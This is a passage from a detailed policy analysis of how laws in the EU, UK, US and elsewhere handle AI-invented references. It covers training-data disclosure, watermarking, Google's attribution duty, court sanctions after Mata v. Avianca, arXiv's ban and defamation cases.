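Kochetkov's design goes beyond existing law, but it does not measure how much a work influenced a model's outputs. He examined 40 laws, court decisions, policy documents and international texts from 2019 to June 2026, including 14 from the US, 11 from the EU and seven from the UK. None requires developers to measure this influence. He had no second person to check his classifications, and he left out data protection law. Still, the finding is easy to believe, since nobody has verified such measurements for large models by retraining them.

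### An invented reference under each rule

Suppose a user asks for papers on RFM analysis and receives the reference that GPT-4.1 invented. The user wants to know whether the paper exists. Peter Fader wants to know whether OpenAI used his article, whose title the model partly reproduced. A regulator wants to know what went wrong. The table assumes that every rule applies to the model and that the developer complies.

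| Rule | The user learns | Fader learns | The regulator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(d) (in force) | What kinds of data the developer used, and how recent they are | Which websites supplied the most data | The same, unless it requests more |
| Code of Practice (voluntary) | Nothing about the reference | Which crawlers to block and where to complain | Whether the developer has a copyright policy |
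| AB 2013 (in force) | Broad types of data and when the developer collected them | Whether the data include any copyrighted works | Whether the developer has published a summary |
| Parliament's itemised list (non-binding request) | Which copyrighted works the developer used | Whether his article is on the list | The same, including works used in retrieval |
| TRAIN Act (pending) | Nothing | Whether the developer used his article, if he owns the copyright | Nothing directly |
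| CLEAR Act (pending) | Which works have notices in the database | Whether there is a notice for his article | The same |
| UK report (no duty yet) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Kochetkov's audited record (proposal) | Aggregate figures | Aggregate figures | Whether, when and on what legal basis the developer took in each work |

Fader would benefit most from the stricter proposals, but even with a complete list of training data, he couldn't tell whether his article led to the false reference. Under any of these rules, the user still wouldn't learn that the RFM paper doesn't exist.

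This is largely because lawmakers wrote these rules with copyright in mind. A copyright holder wants to know whether a company copied a real work, while a user checking a reference needs to know whether the cited work exists at all. AB 2013 is a partial exception, since its author presented it as a way for consumers to compare AI systems, but its twelve items describe the training data and not the reliability of the answers.

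The most useful item for the user is probably the date of the newest training data, which the EU template requires. GPT-6 Astra's data end by 6 August 2026. If the model answers from memory and cites a paper published in October 2026, the reference is almost certainly a guess, unless an earlier version of the paper was already online. OpenAI's Californian summary gives no end date, only a note that collection continues. A cut-off date wouldn't expose the RFM reference, because that paper was supposedly published in 2010.

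The AI Office has a better chance than the public of finding out why a model guesses, because it may be able to see more information. Blankvoort and colleagues note that providers are expected to meet most of the AI Act's requirements through confidential documentation. The office would need to examine the post-training examples and how the developer scored them. OpenAI's public summary for GPT-6 Astra has two sentences on the data that OpenAI and its contractors created to improve the model, and neither mentions how the model learns to admit that it doesn't know.

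## Legal duties on outputs: marking text as AI-made and crediting sources

Some laws regulate a model's outputs rather than the disclosure of its training data. They contain two duties that are easy to confuse: telling people that an AI system produced a text, and telling them which source a statement rests on. Most existing laws on outputs impose only the first, so a provider could comply fully even if its model invented every reference.

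### Three approaches to marking

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be as robust and reliable as is technically feasible. Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt. The Act doesn't prescribe a technique, and the European Commission has left the details to a voluntary code of practice. The code's first draft, from December 2025, called for combining several techniques because none is sufficient alone.

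The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until 2 February 2027, so the deadline for older systems depends on the final text of that amendment.

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act also requires disclosure that a text is AI-generated if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A journal article would probably qualify for this exemption, even if the reviewers never looked at the reference list.

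China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, also cover text. A chatbot's provider must put a visible notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle of the text, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider and the content. Users can ask for text without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it themselves, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. Kochetkov notes that the rules require generated content to be labelled but don't require anyone to attribute its sources.

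California's SB 942 requires providers with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for detecting them. A later law moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. Washington State's HB 1170 has a similar threshold and covers the same three media, according to the National Law Review. Neither law covers text, so neither applies to a reference in a chatbot's written answer.

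### What survives copying and editing

C2PA standardises signed records of how a file was made. The provider's software computes a hash of the file (a short code that changes whenever the data change), adds it to the record, and signs the record. Other software checks the record by recomputing the hash and confirming that the signature leads back to a trusted authority.

Such a record is extremely difficult to forge but easy to lose. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, point out that a screenshot or a social media platform's re-encoding can separate the record from the content. Text loses its record even more easily, because someone who copies a paragraph from a chatbot into a manuscript usually copies only the words.

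A text watermark survives this because it is in the choice of words. In the best-known method, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, software uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists before the model picks each new token, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The division looks random and readers don't notice its effect, but a detector with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

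Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time, and the watermark raises the share of green tokens in the answer to 70%.

| Text checked | Green tokens | Chance of at least this many without a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer, 200 tokens | 140 | About 1 in 100 million |
| The same answer after rewording that leaves half the tokens random | 120 | About 1 in 350 |
| One reference copied from it, 40 tokens | 28 | About 1 in 120 |

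Rewording an answer or taking a short extract weakens the watermark, but copying the whole answer does not. A correct reference may carry an even weaker signal than the table suggests, because when a model reproduces a memorised title, there is only one likely next word at each point and the watermark can change little.

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose, as a test of compliance with Article 50, that a detector should still recognise at least 70% of marked items after six standard alterations, with no more than one false alarm in 10,000. They tested images, audio and video, not text. With that limit on false alarms, a detector couldn't flag the reworded answer or the copied reference in the table. A journal editor who scanned manuscripts for watermarks would therefore probably miss a few invented references pasted into an otherwise human-written text.

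### A perfectly marked answer

Suppose that every mark survives. A user asks for five papers on RFM analysis, and the model invents all five. The provider signs the record, watermarks the text and puts a visible notice at the top. The answer satisfies the marking rules in both the EU and China, even though none of the papers exists.

A notice that AI wrote the text might make some readers more careful, but a person who has just asked a chatbot for references already knows this. The notice is more useful to people who see the text later, such as a colleague who receives the list by email. But it only gives them a reason to check, because it doesn't show which references are wrong.

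### Britain's requirement for Google

In Kochetkov's comparison of jurisdictions, only the UK has a binding duty to credit the sources of AI output, and it applies only to Google. In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allowed it to set rules for Google's conduct. The CMA imposed the Publisher Conduct Requirement on 3 June 2026, and most of it took effect on 3 December.

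The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* contains the binding text. The duty to credit sources covers material that Google collects from the web for search. It applies to AI features within Google's search engine, such as AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not to the separate Gemini assistant. A "publisher" is anyone who makes content available on the web, so a person with their own site has the same protection as a newspaper.

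Google must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that its AI features attribute this material clearly and accurately and give users a clear way to reach it. In doing so, it may consider the user's experience, the look of the page and the diversity of sources. It must also publish an explanation of how it handles attribution and how it ensures and measures factual accuracy.

The notice doesn't define "accurately" or set a maximum error rate. The audit of AI Overviews described earlier found that the cited pages did not support 11% of claims. The CMA has to judge whether a company with that record is taking reasonable steps.

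According to the CMA's decision document, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), an earlier draft of the guidance tried to be more specific about which sources deserve credit by referring to content that made a "significant contribution" to a response. Google objected that this was inherently difficult to determine and could force it to list dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. The CMA acknowledged the ambiguity and technical difficulty and removed the phrase.

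The final requirement calls for accurate credit but doesn't specify how much a page must contribute to earn it. Researchers face essentially the same problem when they try to measure influence. In its *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, the CMA expects Google to publish an explanation of how it identifies the content to attribute. Google therefore chooses the criterion, at least initially. It can also leave out commercial information whose disclosure might significantly harm its legitimate interests, but it must tell the CMA what it has omitted and why.

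The requirement wouldn't prohibit merely inventing the RFM paper. A paper that doesn't exist isn't content Google collected from the web, so there is nobody to credit. But if an AI Overview linked the invented title to a real journal's page, the journal could reasonably complain of inaccurate attribution.

### What publishers want and why Google objects

Publishers want readers to know whose reporting they are using, and to get the site visits that fund it. Attribution also lets users check an answer against its source. During the CMA's consultation, many respondents, including the BBC, the Financial Times and Guardian Media Group, asked for stronger wording than "sufficient" attribution. Suggestions included "prominent" attribution and a minimum standard.

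Google replied that it already has an incentive to credit sources, and that a formal duty could make search worse and even reduce clicks. The first argument is not very convincing on its own, since Strauss and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models rarely gave a clickable citation, although they didn't test AI Overviews. The argument that a duty could make search worse is better, because a long list of links can make it harder to find the one page that supports a sentence.

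Google also objected to publishing measurements of factual accuracy, arguing that they would reveal sensitive information to competitors and be of no use to publishers. The CMA partly agreed. It dropped its request for the figures because nobody could compare them with those of other services if only Google published them, and it kept only the duty to explain how Google measures accuracy. A rule for all large providers would avoid this problem, but the CMA imposed the requirement under powers that apply only to companies it has designated.

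Some respondents wanted a formal process for correcting misattributed content. The CMA decided that this would be too burdensome, because Google might have to handle complaints from a significant share of several billion websites. The CMA considers Google's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons useful, though limited. It also notes that publishers can withdraw affected pages from the AI features, though Google has until March 2027 to provide this option for individual pages. Withdrawal protects a publisher from further misquotation, but it removes a source that might have corrected the answer.

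### How the CMA will measure compliance

Google largely reports on its own compliance. The CMA's *Notice under Section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires written reports from an officer whom Google appoints. The first is due on 3 January 2027, the second in July, and later ones annually. The officer must explain how Google has complied, provide supporting data and internal documents, and declare that they took reasonable steps to make sure the report was complete and accurate.

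The reporting notice requires more from Google on publishers' controls than on attribution. Google must supply data on the controls, such as the number of publishers using them, while for attribution it must describe its approach, any changes and the steps it has taken. The notice does not specifically require a figure for how often links support the claims beside them. Google must give details of any audits, but the notice doesn't order the independent audit that several publishers had requested. The CMA can use its formal powers to demand more evidence.

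Google must also give publishers data on how often their content appears in AI features and how often users click on it. Dobler (2026), in *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*, advises website owners to check their share of UK traffic in Google's Search Console. The data on appearances and clicks help publishers decide whether to stay in the AI features, but they are a poor measure of accuracy because a misleading summary can attract many clicks.

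A better measure would be to take a random sample of UK answers, have people compare each claim with its cited page, and publish the share of claims the pages support. Researchers have already done something similar for AI Overviews, so the CMA could commission such an audit without access to Google's model.

The requirement applies only to output shown to people in the UK, and the CMA accepts the location reported by a user's device as evidence of where they are. It covers publishers in any country, but a publisher in London gains no protection when Google shows its material to a reader in Paris. Google can apply this limit because it already tracks where its users are. It could also choose to extend the same attribution to other countries.

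### The American Inference Data Use Record

The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a US proposal that Senator Marsha Blackburn outlined in December 2025, would have required developers to disclose the data their models use while answering. The National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) reported in January that developers would have to publish an Inference Data Use Record alongside one for training data. Kochetkov adds that they would update the inference record monthly and that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would enforce the duty.

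The record may no longer be in the bill. Blackburn released a draft text in March 2026. The contents list from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn has a title on AI copyright, transparency and training data, but its only two sections concern fair use and unauthorised derivative works. Neither the office's summary, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), nor the analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), mentions the record. Kochetkov still describes the record, possibly from the earlier outline, and lists the bill as not yet introduced.

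Even if Congress revived the proposal for a monthly record, the record might not connect a source with an answer. A newspaper could learn that a company had used its site in May, but a user would need to know which article supported a particular sentence. An answer from the model's memory might leave no entry. The National Law Review warns that the record could conflict with trade secrets. That concern is more serious for a full list of a company's data sources than for a page the system has already linked in an answer.

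The March draft would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for watermarks and provenance information. Providers of some AI tools would also have to let owners of creative or journalistic content attach provenance information to their work, and the bill would prohibit removing that information. This could help identify a newspaper's photograph as it circulates online, but the text a model generates does not carry provenance information from every article it was trained on.

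### Crediting a source in three kinds of answer

Suppose a user asks three systems which paper connected RFM analysis with customer lifetime value. The first retrieves a page about the 2005 article by Fader, Hardie and Lee. The second gives, from memory, the reference that GPT-4.1 invented. The third retrieves the same page but adds from memory that banks soon adopted the method. A duty to credit the source could mean two things, and which one it means matters for all three systems.

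| Answer | Show a retrieved page that supports the claim | Show where the model got the claim |
|---|---|---|
| From a retrieved page | The provider can link the page and the passage | The provider can change or remove the page and run the model again, but the result may be ambiguous |
| From memory | There is no such page, and the provider can state that | Nobody has a verified method for a large model |
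| Both | The provider can link the first claim and mark the second as having no retrieved source | The provider can test the page's effect, but can't reliably separate it from memory |

The duty is well defined for the first answer. The user can open the page and see whether it names the article, and the system's log can confirm that the page was retrieved. If four retrieved pages contain the same details, the user needs only one, but all four publishers may want credit. A law would have to specify whether citing one supporting page is enough, and either rule is technically possible.

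The second answer has no retrieved page to credit. Attaching a real article found afterwards would only make the false reference look genuine. The provider can honestly state that the system retrieved nothing, which is true whether the answer is right or wrong.

The British notice is unclear on whether Google must credit pages used only to train a model. It requires attribution for web content "in" the AI features, and elsewhere it treats training and retrieval as two ways of using that content. A broad reading would require Google to identify the training pages behind an answer. The CMA seems unlikely to have intended this, since it removed "significant contribution" partly because of the technical difficulty.

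The third answer is harder than it looks. If the system puts one link at the end of the paragraph, the user will assume the linked page supports both claims. The provider can avoid this by linking each claim separately and marking the one about banks as having no retrieved source. But a model might put both claims in one sentence, such as "The 2005 method, which banks soon adopted, uses iso-value curves." Software would have to split the sentence before checking it, and could miss one of the claims, as sometimes happened in the audit of AI Overviews.

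The provider also cannot use the model's citations to determine which half came from the page, because they are not a reliable record of what the model used. Separate software could compare the claim about banks with the page and find that the page does not support it, without determining where the model learned the claim.

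## Who must check: users, publishers and the companies that provide the models

When a model answers from memory, nobody can reliably show where a claim came from. The law can avoid that problem by making someone responsible for a false reference, whatever its origin. That could be the user who relied on it, the publisher who printed it, or the company that provided the model. So far, users have received nearly all the penalties.

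### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in a New York state court over a personal injury. Avianca had the case moved to federal court and asked for it to be dismissed. Mata's lawyers had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to look for precedents. According to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions, their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with made-up quotations.

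Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases. Mata's lawyers then gave the court what they said were copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those too. Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had said yes.

In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He penalised them for failing to check the cases and for standing by them after the other side had raised doubts.

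The judge didn't need to know anything about ChatGPT's training data, because nobody could find the cases and the lawyers were responsible for the filing. Courts often don't know which product a lawyer used. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found 587 US entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database. For 466 of them, the database lists the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified".

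### Two thousand court decisions

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, recalls hoping that publicity about the Mata case would stop other professionals from making the same mistake, a hope he now calls naive. In May 2025 the database had 129 cases from 12 countries, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. It had 1,455 a year later, then grew by about five a day to 2,184 by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were from the United States.

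Charlotin's database includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It therefore misses every invented case that nobody noticed. It also includes warnings, so its total of 2,184 is not the number of people punished.

Other counts are rising too. *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (Vernier, 2026) reports 284 Canadian judgments that mention improper use of AI and no sign of a slowdown. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) lists confirmed and suspected cases together. According to *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling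 that an AI system had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

Judgments can contain citation errors too. Mach (2026), in *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*, reports that the Canadian court's chief justice promised to review those decisions. An inaccurate citation doesn't prove that the judge used AI, since people also make these mistakes.

### What courts do about it

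The penalties vary a great deal, and they depend heavily on how the lawyer behaves once someone has found the error.

| Case | Penalty | What counted against the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204, the highest figure in the database for a US case involving a lawyer | Someone deleted the fake cases but left in the statements of law they had supported |
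| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | $2,500 | The lawyer was not forthcoming with the court |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from practising before the court | The lawyers did not disclose their AI use when they corrected the filing |
| European Court of Human Rights, November 2026 | Two-year exclusion from representing applicants | The lawyer made many repeated errors and had not checked some citations at all |

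The Oregon case shows why removing a false citation is not enough, because the sentence it was cited for stays in the document without even an apparent source.

According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026), the lawyer cited nonexistent cases and nonexistent paragraphs of genuine judgments. She also miscited real cases that were irrelevant or contradicted her argument. The judges thought a cursory search of the court's free database would have exposed many of the errors.

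Some courts have turned the duty to check into a written rule. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a US state that amended its court rules to require verification that the authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited". Such a rule applies equally to a lawyer who used ChatGPT and one who copied a bad citation from an old brief. The Fifth Circuit, however, decided against requiring every lawyer to certify how they had used AI, and the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement only on the firm it had sanctioned.

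A user who buys a specialist product keeps the duty to check its output. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research service Westlaw. The Sixth Circuit warned that the risk of error remains even with tools from trusted legal companies. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that put the error rate of such tools at 17% to 33%, though the companies have probably changed their products since.

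### Have sanctions slowed the problem?

The number of US entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025. Vaquill counted 361 for 2026 by 12 October. Sanctions have not stopped the problem, but it might have grown faster without them. More lawyers now use AI, and opponents know to look for fake cases. Nobody knows the total number of AI-assisted filings, which we would need to tell whether the typical lawyer has become more careful.

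The effect may be limited. People without a lawyer account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries. They have no professional licence to lose, and many have probably never heard of *Mata*. Among lawyers, only 116 of the 587 entries record a professional sanction. The median penalty in the 158 entries that give an amount is $3,000. If a lawyer expects a one-in-twenty chance of being caught and having to pay $3,000, the expected cost is $150, which may be less than the value of the time needed to check the citations properly. Damage to the lawyer's reputation would add to that, and is probably the stronger deterrent.

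Courts also have a check that most institutions lack, because the opposing lawyer is paid to read the citations and gains from finding a fake one. This works less well when both sides take the same shortcut. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases* (Amir, 2026) describes a US judge who removed lawyers after finding that both sides had used AI.

### Reports without an opponent

Nobody has the job of checking references when a consultancy delivers a report to a government. In 2025 Deloitte charged about A$440,000 to review the computer system that Australia uses to penalise jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited works that did not exist and misquoted a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department that commissioned the report said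 its substance and recommendations had not changed.

Rudge noted that the corrected version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim was not based on any particular source. The refund penalised the false references, but it could not show whether the conclusions were based on the new ones or someone had just found those papers afterwards.

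South Africa's government went further in 2026 and withdrew its draft national AI policy after invented works were found in the reference list. In both cases, outsiders checked the references after publication, and they would have had far less reason to check a report that attracted no attention.

### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv, the preprint server, has long held everyone who signs a paper fully responsible for its contents, however they were produced. In May 2026 it attached a penalty. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for submissions with "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors hadn't checked a model's output. 404 Media quotes his reasoning that in such cases "we can't trust anything in the paper". Invented references are one of his examples. Another is a leftover remark from the model, such as an offer to make further changes.

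Accounts differ on what happens after the year-long suspension. Aaron Tay, a librarian in Singapore, writes that the author can post further papers only after a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that whether this restriction applies depends on the reason for the suspension, and that it typically ends after three such papers. Co-authors usually share the blame, unless someone added their names without consent. arXiv expects a collaboration of thousands to find and discipline the person responsible.

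"Incontrovertible" is a demanding standard, and it should be, because an author can get a wrong title from a faulty citation button or someone else's reference list without using a chatbot. A chatbot's remark left in the text is much better evidence of careless AI use than a single title that appears in no index.

arXiv's ban is also difficult to enforce. arXiv relies on detection software and complaints from readers, but Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports doubts among research integrity experts that it can police the ban at scale. arXiv's own figures show 40,363 submissions and almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). If only 1% of those submissions had an invented reference, arXiv would have to judge about 400 papers that month. The audit by Zhao and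 colleagues found that most invented references got past arXiv's moderators before the ban.

In October arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month. Gault (2026) describes this as the latest in a series of restrictions, including a requirement that new authors get an endorsement from an established one. Submissions rose again that month, to 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A cap saves moderators' time, but it doesn't stop authors from submitting papers with invented references.

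### Conferences and automatic checks

Machine-learning conferences have similar rules. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR required authors to disclose their use of language models, held them responsible for the results, and said it could reject a paper without review if they broke these rules. But organisers disagree about how much an invented reference matters. In January 2026 the detection company GPTZero reported invented references in about fifty papers accepted by NeurIPS, another conference. The organisers replied that such errors did not necessarily invalidate a paper's content.

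For an experimental paper, that position is more reasonable than Dietterich's, because the measurements may still be sound even if an invented reference supports a background sentence. In a literature review, however, the references are the evidence, so one invented reference is a good reason to check all the others.

Journals could check every reference automatically, but so few references are invented that even a low rate of false alarms causes trouble. Suppose a publisher checks 100,000 references and 270 are invented, the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for biomedical papers. The table shows what happens if the software catches 90% of the invented references.

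| Genuine references wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 243 | 4,987 | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 243 | 997 | 20% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 243 | 25 | 91% |

The first row is close to what a publisher would get by only searching two large databases for each title, because about one reference in twenty in that audit had no match at first. The last row has the same share of correct alarms as the *Lancet* team estimated for its audit, which covered only references with a PubMed identifier. A journal would also have to check references without one.

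A journal can manage with the middle row if it responds to an alarm by asking the author about the reference. Someone who has read the cited paper can usually send a copy within minutes. Automatic rejection would mostly hurt people who cite old books, local reports and work in languages that the databases cover badly.

### Can a person sue over a false answer?

Providers have mostly escaped liability. *Walters v. OpenAI* was the first major US defamation case about a chatbot to reach judgment. It arose after the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about gun rights. The summary it produced included an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money, but Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl soon established that the answer was false and did not publish it.

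A Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors and other signs that it was unreliable. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. The judge gave weight to the company's efforts to reduce errors and did not accept that releasing a product known to make mistakes is negligent in itself. Third, Walters could not recover damages because the only person who read the statement had not believed it.

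Critics worry most about the first ground, because a provider could rely on a general warning however often its model is wrong. But the case was unusually weak, and one in which a reader believed the answer and acted on it would be harder to decide. Other American disputes have ended without a ruling on this point. Jeffery Battle brought a claim against Microsoft over a Bing summary that confused him with a convicted man of a similar name, and Microsoft had it sent to private arbitration. Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser.

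In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg, Germany, issued an interim order against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely stated that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated the statement as xAI's own. The order is provisional, but it shows that a warning about errors won't protect a provider everywhere.

None of this does much for the user who was given the invented RFM paper. Defamation law protects the reputations of people and organisations, and crediting Ravindra Chitturi with a dull article on customer data probably doesn't harm his reputation, though attributing an invented paper with faked results to a real scientist might harm theirs.

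### Accuracy under data protection law

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, whether or not an error damages someone's reputation. Companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. A false statement that a living researcher wrote a certain paper is arguably inaccurate personal data.

The Austrian campaign group noyb has tested this principle twice against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had told him that it could block some answers about him but could not correct the date. The regulator passed the complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, and the Irish regulator was still handling it in March 2025.

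That month noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely described him as convicted of murdering two of his children, and mixed this with true details such as his home town. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model, and that OpenAI could not simply hide it from users.

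But the model may contain no stored sentence about Holmen to erase. A regulator can more easily test what the model writes, by asking it the same question many times, with and without search. The regulator could then require the company to keep the rate of false answers about a complainant below a set level.

### Italy's case about warnings

Consumer law deals with what a company tells its customers, so a regulator can act without proving that a particular answer harmed anyone. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek, alleging that it did not warn users clearly and immediately enough that its chatbot could make things up. The authority had closed the case by early 2026 without finding an infringement, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings, including for users who read Italian.

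A clearer warning would be easy to add and hard to object to, but Mata's lawyers would probably have ignored it, and lawyers in 2026 still cite invented cases even though the risk is well known. A label on an individual reference, such as "this reference came from memory, and no database lists it", would be much more useful, and the provider would have to search the databases before adding it.

### Who can prevent the error most cheaply?

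In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should often fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. At first glance, this seems to be the user. Searching for a title takes about a minute, and the user knows whether the reference is for a court filing or casual use. The person who files or publishes the document also decides whether to rely on the reference.

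Even a quick check adds up when many people have to repeat it. If a million users each check ten references at a minute apiece, they spend about 167,000 hours, or some 90 working years. A provider can instead build one automatic look-up and run it before users see the answer. Users also differ in what they can check. Mata's lawyers turned to ChatGPT partly because their subscription to a legal database was limited, and a litigant without a lawyer may have no subscription. People who don't know that models invent references won't check them.

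The provider's look-up has limits too, since it would flag some real works that the databases lack and would miss miscitations. If providers had to pay for every invented reference, they might have their models refuse most requests for sources, even those the models could answer well. And a developer that releases a model's parameters for anyone to download can't check what the model writes on other people's computers.

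The two kinds of check are therefore worth assigning separately. A company that runs a chatbot is better placed to confirm that a work exists before showing it, or to state clearly that it couldn't. Whoever signs the document is better placed to read the work and decide whether it supports the claim. Existing law already comes close to assigning the second check this way in court, where a lawyer answers for the whole filing. On the first check, a claimant alleging that a provider was negligent now has a better example than Walters had, because researchers have shown that an automatic check can remove most dead links from a model's answers.

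## Could law require claims to be traceable? The argument premise by premise

A traceability rule would oblige companies to be able to show where each of their models' claims came from. The case for such a rule has five premises:

1. Invented references do serious harm.
2. Tracing claims to their sources would prevent or expose invented references.
3. Tracing is feasible.
4. A regulator could verify that companies comply.
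5. The benefits exceed the costs.

The argument works only if "tracing" means the same thing in every premise. The second premise is easy to defend if tracing means a chatbot linking to web pages, and the third if it means software searching training data, but a law that required one would not provide the other.

### How serious is the harm?

A single invented reference rarely does serious harm, so the people most concerned about the harm argue that it accumulates. Haber (2026), in *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, describes fabricated citations in government reports, research papers and legal briefs as "systemic contamination" rather than sporadic error. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell make a similar argument in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024) about "careless speech", their term for confident, helpful-sounding answers that contain small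 errors and misleading references. They expect the damage to science, education and public debate to build up, and they want the law to make providers reduce it.

There is some evidence that invented references are accumulating. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that match no real publication and appear only in other papers' reference lists. Someone who looks up an invented title may therefore find a record of it. Invented references also distribute credit unfairly. When one names a real researcher, that person has on average 68.8% more publications than the researchers credited in comparable real references. Radu and Rocher (2026) worry in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models* that careless citation of this kind will further erase work that already gets too little credit.

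It is much harder to say how many bad decisions have resulted. Invented references are still rare in print, and a reader can often expose one with a quick search. Miscitation is probably more common and was a problem long before ChatGPT.

Still, an invented reference shows that the author did not read the source, so the sentence it supports may have no basis. How much that matters depends on the document. The first premise is true enough to justify a rule that imposes little burden, but it can't justify a rule regardless of the burden.

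### Would tracing catch invented references?

A duty to show sources would catch invented references if the company had to show a document that contains the claim, because no company can produce a paper that doesn't exist. The duty could miss them if the company only had to identify the training documents behind the claim, because an invented reference such as the RFM paper has those too.

Hohensinner and colleagues suggest that investigators could trace misinformation to the flawed data it came from. That might work if the model had copied an error, such as an invented reference that a journal had already published, but it would not work if the model had assembled the false reference from accurate records of real papers.

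Longpre and colleagues, who argue for provenance standards, avoid this mistake. They want a single standard for documenting datasets, with records that software can search, that others can verify, and that still credit the original sources when someone repackages the data. Regulators would set minimum standards for major developers and help fund shared libraries of these records. The proposal covers datasets, not individual answers, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a data standard "cannot directly address most AI harms or risks", but argue that it is a prerequisite for assessing them. This is a good defence where the risk is bias or the use of work without consent, but even a perfect record of the datasets would not reveal that the RFM paper is invented.

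### Is tracing feasible?

When a system retrieves pages before answering, the company can already show those pages. For answers from memory, Hohensinner and colleagues state that language models currently cannot trace their output back to the original data.

A supporter could reply that laws sometimes succeed in requiring technology that doesn't exist yet. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90% cut in the main pollutants from new cars within about five years. The deadlines slipped, but carmakers had begun fitting catalytic converters by 1975. Inspectors could measure a car's exhaust, however, whereas checking whether software has named the right training documents would mean retraining a large model without them, probably many times. A company facing a deadline could install software that names plausible documents, and neither the company nor the regulator would know whether it worked.

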